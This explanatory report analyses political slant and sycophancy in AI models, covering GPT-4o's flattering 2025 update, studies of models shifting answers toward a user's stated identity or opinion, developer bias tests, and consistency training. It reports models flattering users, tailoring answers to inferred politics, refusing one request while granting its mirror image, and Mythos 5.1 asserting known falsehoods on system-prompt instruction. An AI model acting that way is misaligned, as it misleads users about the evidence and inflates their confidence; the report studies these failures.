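The same arithmetic favours the truth if 60% of raters prefer the correction. Raters are more likely to prefer it when they can check the answer, as with a sum or a line of code. Approval is a worse guide on contested history or the effects of a policy, where raters may have only their own opinions to check an answer against.

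OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It withdrew the update within days. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial before the release had seemed to like the new version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate.

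Users can trigger sycophancy by stating an opinion or by saying who they are. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these two causes. They gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides of a policy question. Some prompts added a political profile of the user, some an opinion, and some both. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, then rated each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers measured how far the additions moved the rating.

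The models most swayed by users' opinions were not necessarily those most swayed by users' identities, so a developer who fixed one kind of sycophancy could easily miss the other. The combined effect of opinion and identity was generally smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Fu and colleagues also used the system prompt to give some models a political character. This changed a model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user moved it. Telling a model to be a centrist may therefore not stop it from shifting toward its users' views.

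Sycophancy makes a model's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. Suppose a model agrees with users 95% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.19, so it should raise a user's confidence from 60% to 64%. A user who mistook the model for an independent adviser whose agreement had a likelihood ratio of 9 would become 93% confident. The model could cause this overconfidence even if its own credences were perfectly calibrated.

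### How developers measure slant

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. There are five prompts for each topic, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
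- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, while GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had more effect than conservative ones.

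OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. That figure counts every answer, including ones about recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased. The test also left out answers that use web search, where the choice of sources can introduce bias too.

Anthropic measures political even-handedness by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the pair fails. On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Small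 differences between these scores mean little, partly because Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct the Claude models to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt.

In both tests, a developer's own model graded that developer's products. Anthropic checked for favouritism by having GPT-5 grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes disagreements in which GPT-5 passed a pair even though one answer said only that the issue was complex, or one side got a more persuasive case. Agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are neutral, since two models that learned from similar text may share a slant.

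Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, updates the results to September 2026. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed 98.3% of the time, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of political requests, down from 5.1%. The leading developers have little room left to improve on this measure of even-handedness.

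### When the answer depends on who asks

Academic researchers more often give models political questionnaires, which usually place them on the left. A common one is the Political Compass Test, which asks how far people agree with 62 statements and places them on an economic and a social scale. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight open models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, format and other details. Most models scored on the libertarian left on average, but the language, the answer format and the wording of the instructions all considerably affected the scores.

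Debevc and colleagues also warn that a score at the centre doesn't necessarily mean a model is moderate. Their design averages over different orders of the answer options, so a model that picks options at random lands exactly in the middle. The smallest models scored near the centre, perhaps because the content of the statements hardly affected their answers.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether the leftward lean is itself partly sycophancy. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed only what the asker said about themselves. For 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, they checked whether a model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. In a separate test on 30 questions, they asked each model which answer the asker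 wanted to hear.

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats (range across models) | Model thinks the asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be progressive had much less effect. Törnberg and Schimmel measured the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters, and found that the rightward shift was 8 times the leftward one. The shares in the table give a ratio closer to three, and the models had less room to move left because they started on the left.

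The researchers' explanation is that the models already assumed a left-leaning audience. When they asked the models to describe who was likely asking the questions, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher hardly changed their answers, as one would expect if the models had already assumed it.

Another possible explanation is that the model was trying to follow an instruction rather than flatter the user. The prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could misread as a request to answer in the character of a conservative Republican. But the pattern also appeared, more weakly, when the user claimed to work for a liberal or a conservative think tank, which is harder to misread that way.

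So part of the measured lean is accommodation, but probably not all of it. Averaging the results for the two opposite identities is a crude way to cancel the asker's influence, since one identity may be a stronger cue than the other. The average, using the middle of each range in the table, is about 59% of answers closer to Democrats, which is less than the usual 70–77% but still above half.

### Even-handedness and accuracy

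On a factual question, one party's supporters may be closer to the truth, so a model equally distant from Democrats and Republicans is not necessarily accurate. A model that always took the midpoint between their views would change its answers whenever public opinion changed, even if the evidence stayed the same.

Whether even-handedness is the right standard depends on the task. Some of Anthropic's paired prompts ask for a persuasive essay or a funny story. Both users want an advocate, and giving one of them a worse advocate would be unfair. Equal treatment also makes sense for questions of value, such as how to balance liberty against equality. But other prompts ask the model to evaluate the evidence for a position. Large studies have found no link between childhood vaccines and autism, so a model could offer equally strong evidence for both sides only by exaggerating one of them. Accurate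 answers to such a pair would be uneven, so they should lose marks under the grader's criteria.

False balance makes a model's probabilities less accurate, and a scoring rule can measure by how much. If the evidence supports a claim at 90%, a model that gives it a probability of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.09. A model that gives it 50% for the sake of balance has a worse expected score of 0.25.

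Both companies try to allow for this. Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate on every topic, but to give several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate and where there is a consensus, and the test would not detect a slant in those decisions. The US order has the same problem because it requires both truth and neutrality, and officials may disagree about which claims are true.

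A better standard is to treat evidence the same way whichever side it helps. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says "I hate cats", who isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. Likewise, a machine that applied the same tests to every claim would be unbiased even if most of its conclusions pleased one party.

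For factual claims, auditors could measure departures from this standard by separating the claims that would please the left from those that would please the right:

political bias = (average credence − share true) for left-pleasing claims − (average credence − share true) for right-pleasing claims

Suppose that 60% of the claims in each group are true, and a model gives the first group an average credence of 70% and the second 50%. It overestimates the first group by 10 percentage points and underestimates the second by 10, so its average error over equal numbers of both is zero, but its political bias is 20 points. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic don't measure this bias, because they grade how a model presents an issue and don't score its credences against known answers. Scoring credences this way requires known answers, so it can't show whether a model is fair about abortion or Caesar's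 motives.

### Whether training, competition and audits correct slant

Optimists reply that designers can train bias out of a model as easily as they can train it in, and that developers who don't will lose customers when outsiders expose them. The first claim has good support. Reinforcement learning with a Brier penalty made small models state their confidence more accurately, and Phan and colleagues similarly improved political consistency.

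Phan and colleagues paired subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. A grader scored each pair of answers for equal rhetoric, looking for 38 techniques such as adding caveats to only one side, and scored each answer for helpfulness. Both scores matter because a model can be balanced by being equally evasive with everyone, or helpful by adopting whatever slant the user asks for. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with rewards for both qualities.

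| Model | Equal rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

After training on only about a thousand prompts, a small model outperformed every leading model in the test. It also improved on a different task, choosing between outcomes that affected different groups of people. Before the training, its choices placed a lower implicit value on the lives of other racial groups than on those of white people. Afterwards, the values were much closer to equal.

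But the training aimed at balance rather than truth. For each topic, the researchers generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the reward for rhetoric was highest for answers midway between them. That is reasonable for topics such as Obama and Reagan. On a factual question where the evidence favoured one side, the same reward would push the model away from the best-supported answer. The training also relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge what counts as balanced, and the final test relied on GPT-5.5, although neither model treated the two sides equally itself.

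The results for the leading models count against the second half of the reply. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a long critique of Christianity under ten headings, but given the same request about Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements. Competition and published audits had not removed such differences by 2026, and Grok 4.3 did worse than Grok 4.1 Fast. These low scores are compatible with the high ones in Anthropic's test, because Phan and colleagues looked for subtler differences in wording. But they suggest that developers have corrected the kinds of slant they measure more thoroughly than other kinds.

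Competition works best against slant that is sudden and obvious. Users noticed Grok's outbursts almost at once, and xAI reversed the changes. A slant that every major model shares is harder to notice, because switching models doesn't reveal it. Competition can also make slant worse. Users may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o suggested, and a company can attract customers by offering a model that shares their politics. In China, a provider that answered more candidly than its rivals could be breaking the law.

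Outside audits are more promising, since some of the failures described here are easy to detect. An auditor can keep the evidence the same, vary the asker's identity, the country or the language, and check whether the answer changes. Audits with one fixed prompt miss these differences, and a developer who trains a model to pass such audits may leave the differences in place.

Even a model that passed every such test could assert something false if instructed to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, despite scoring 98.3% for even-handedness, was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knew were false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. Better calibration would not have helped, because its beliefs were already accurate. Users could protect themselves if they could read the system prompt, but a company that builds its product on someone else's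 model may keep the prompt secret.
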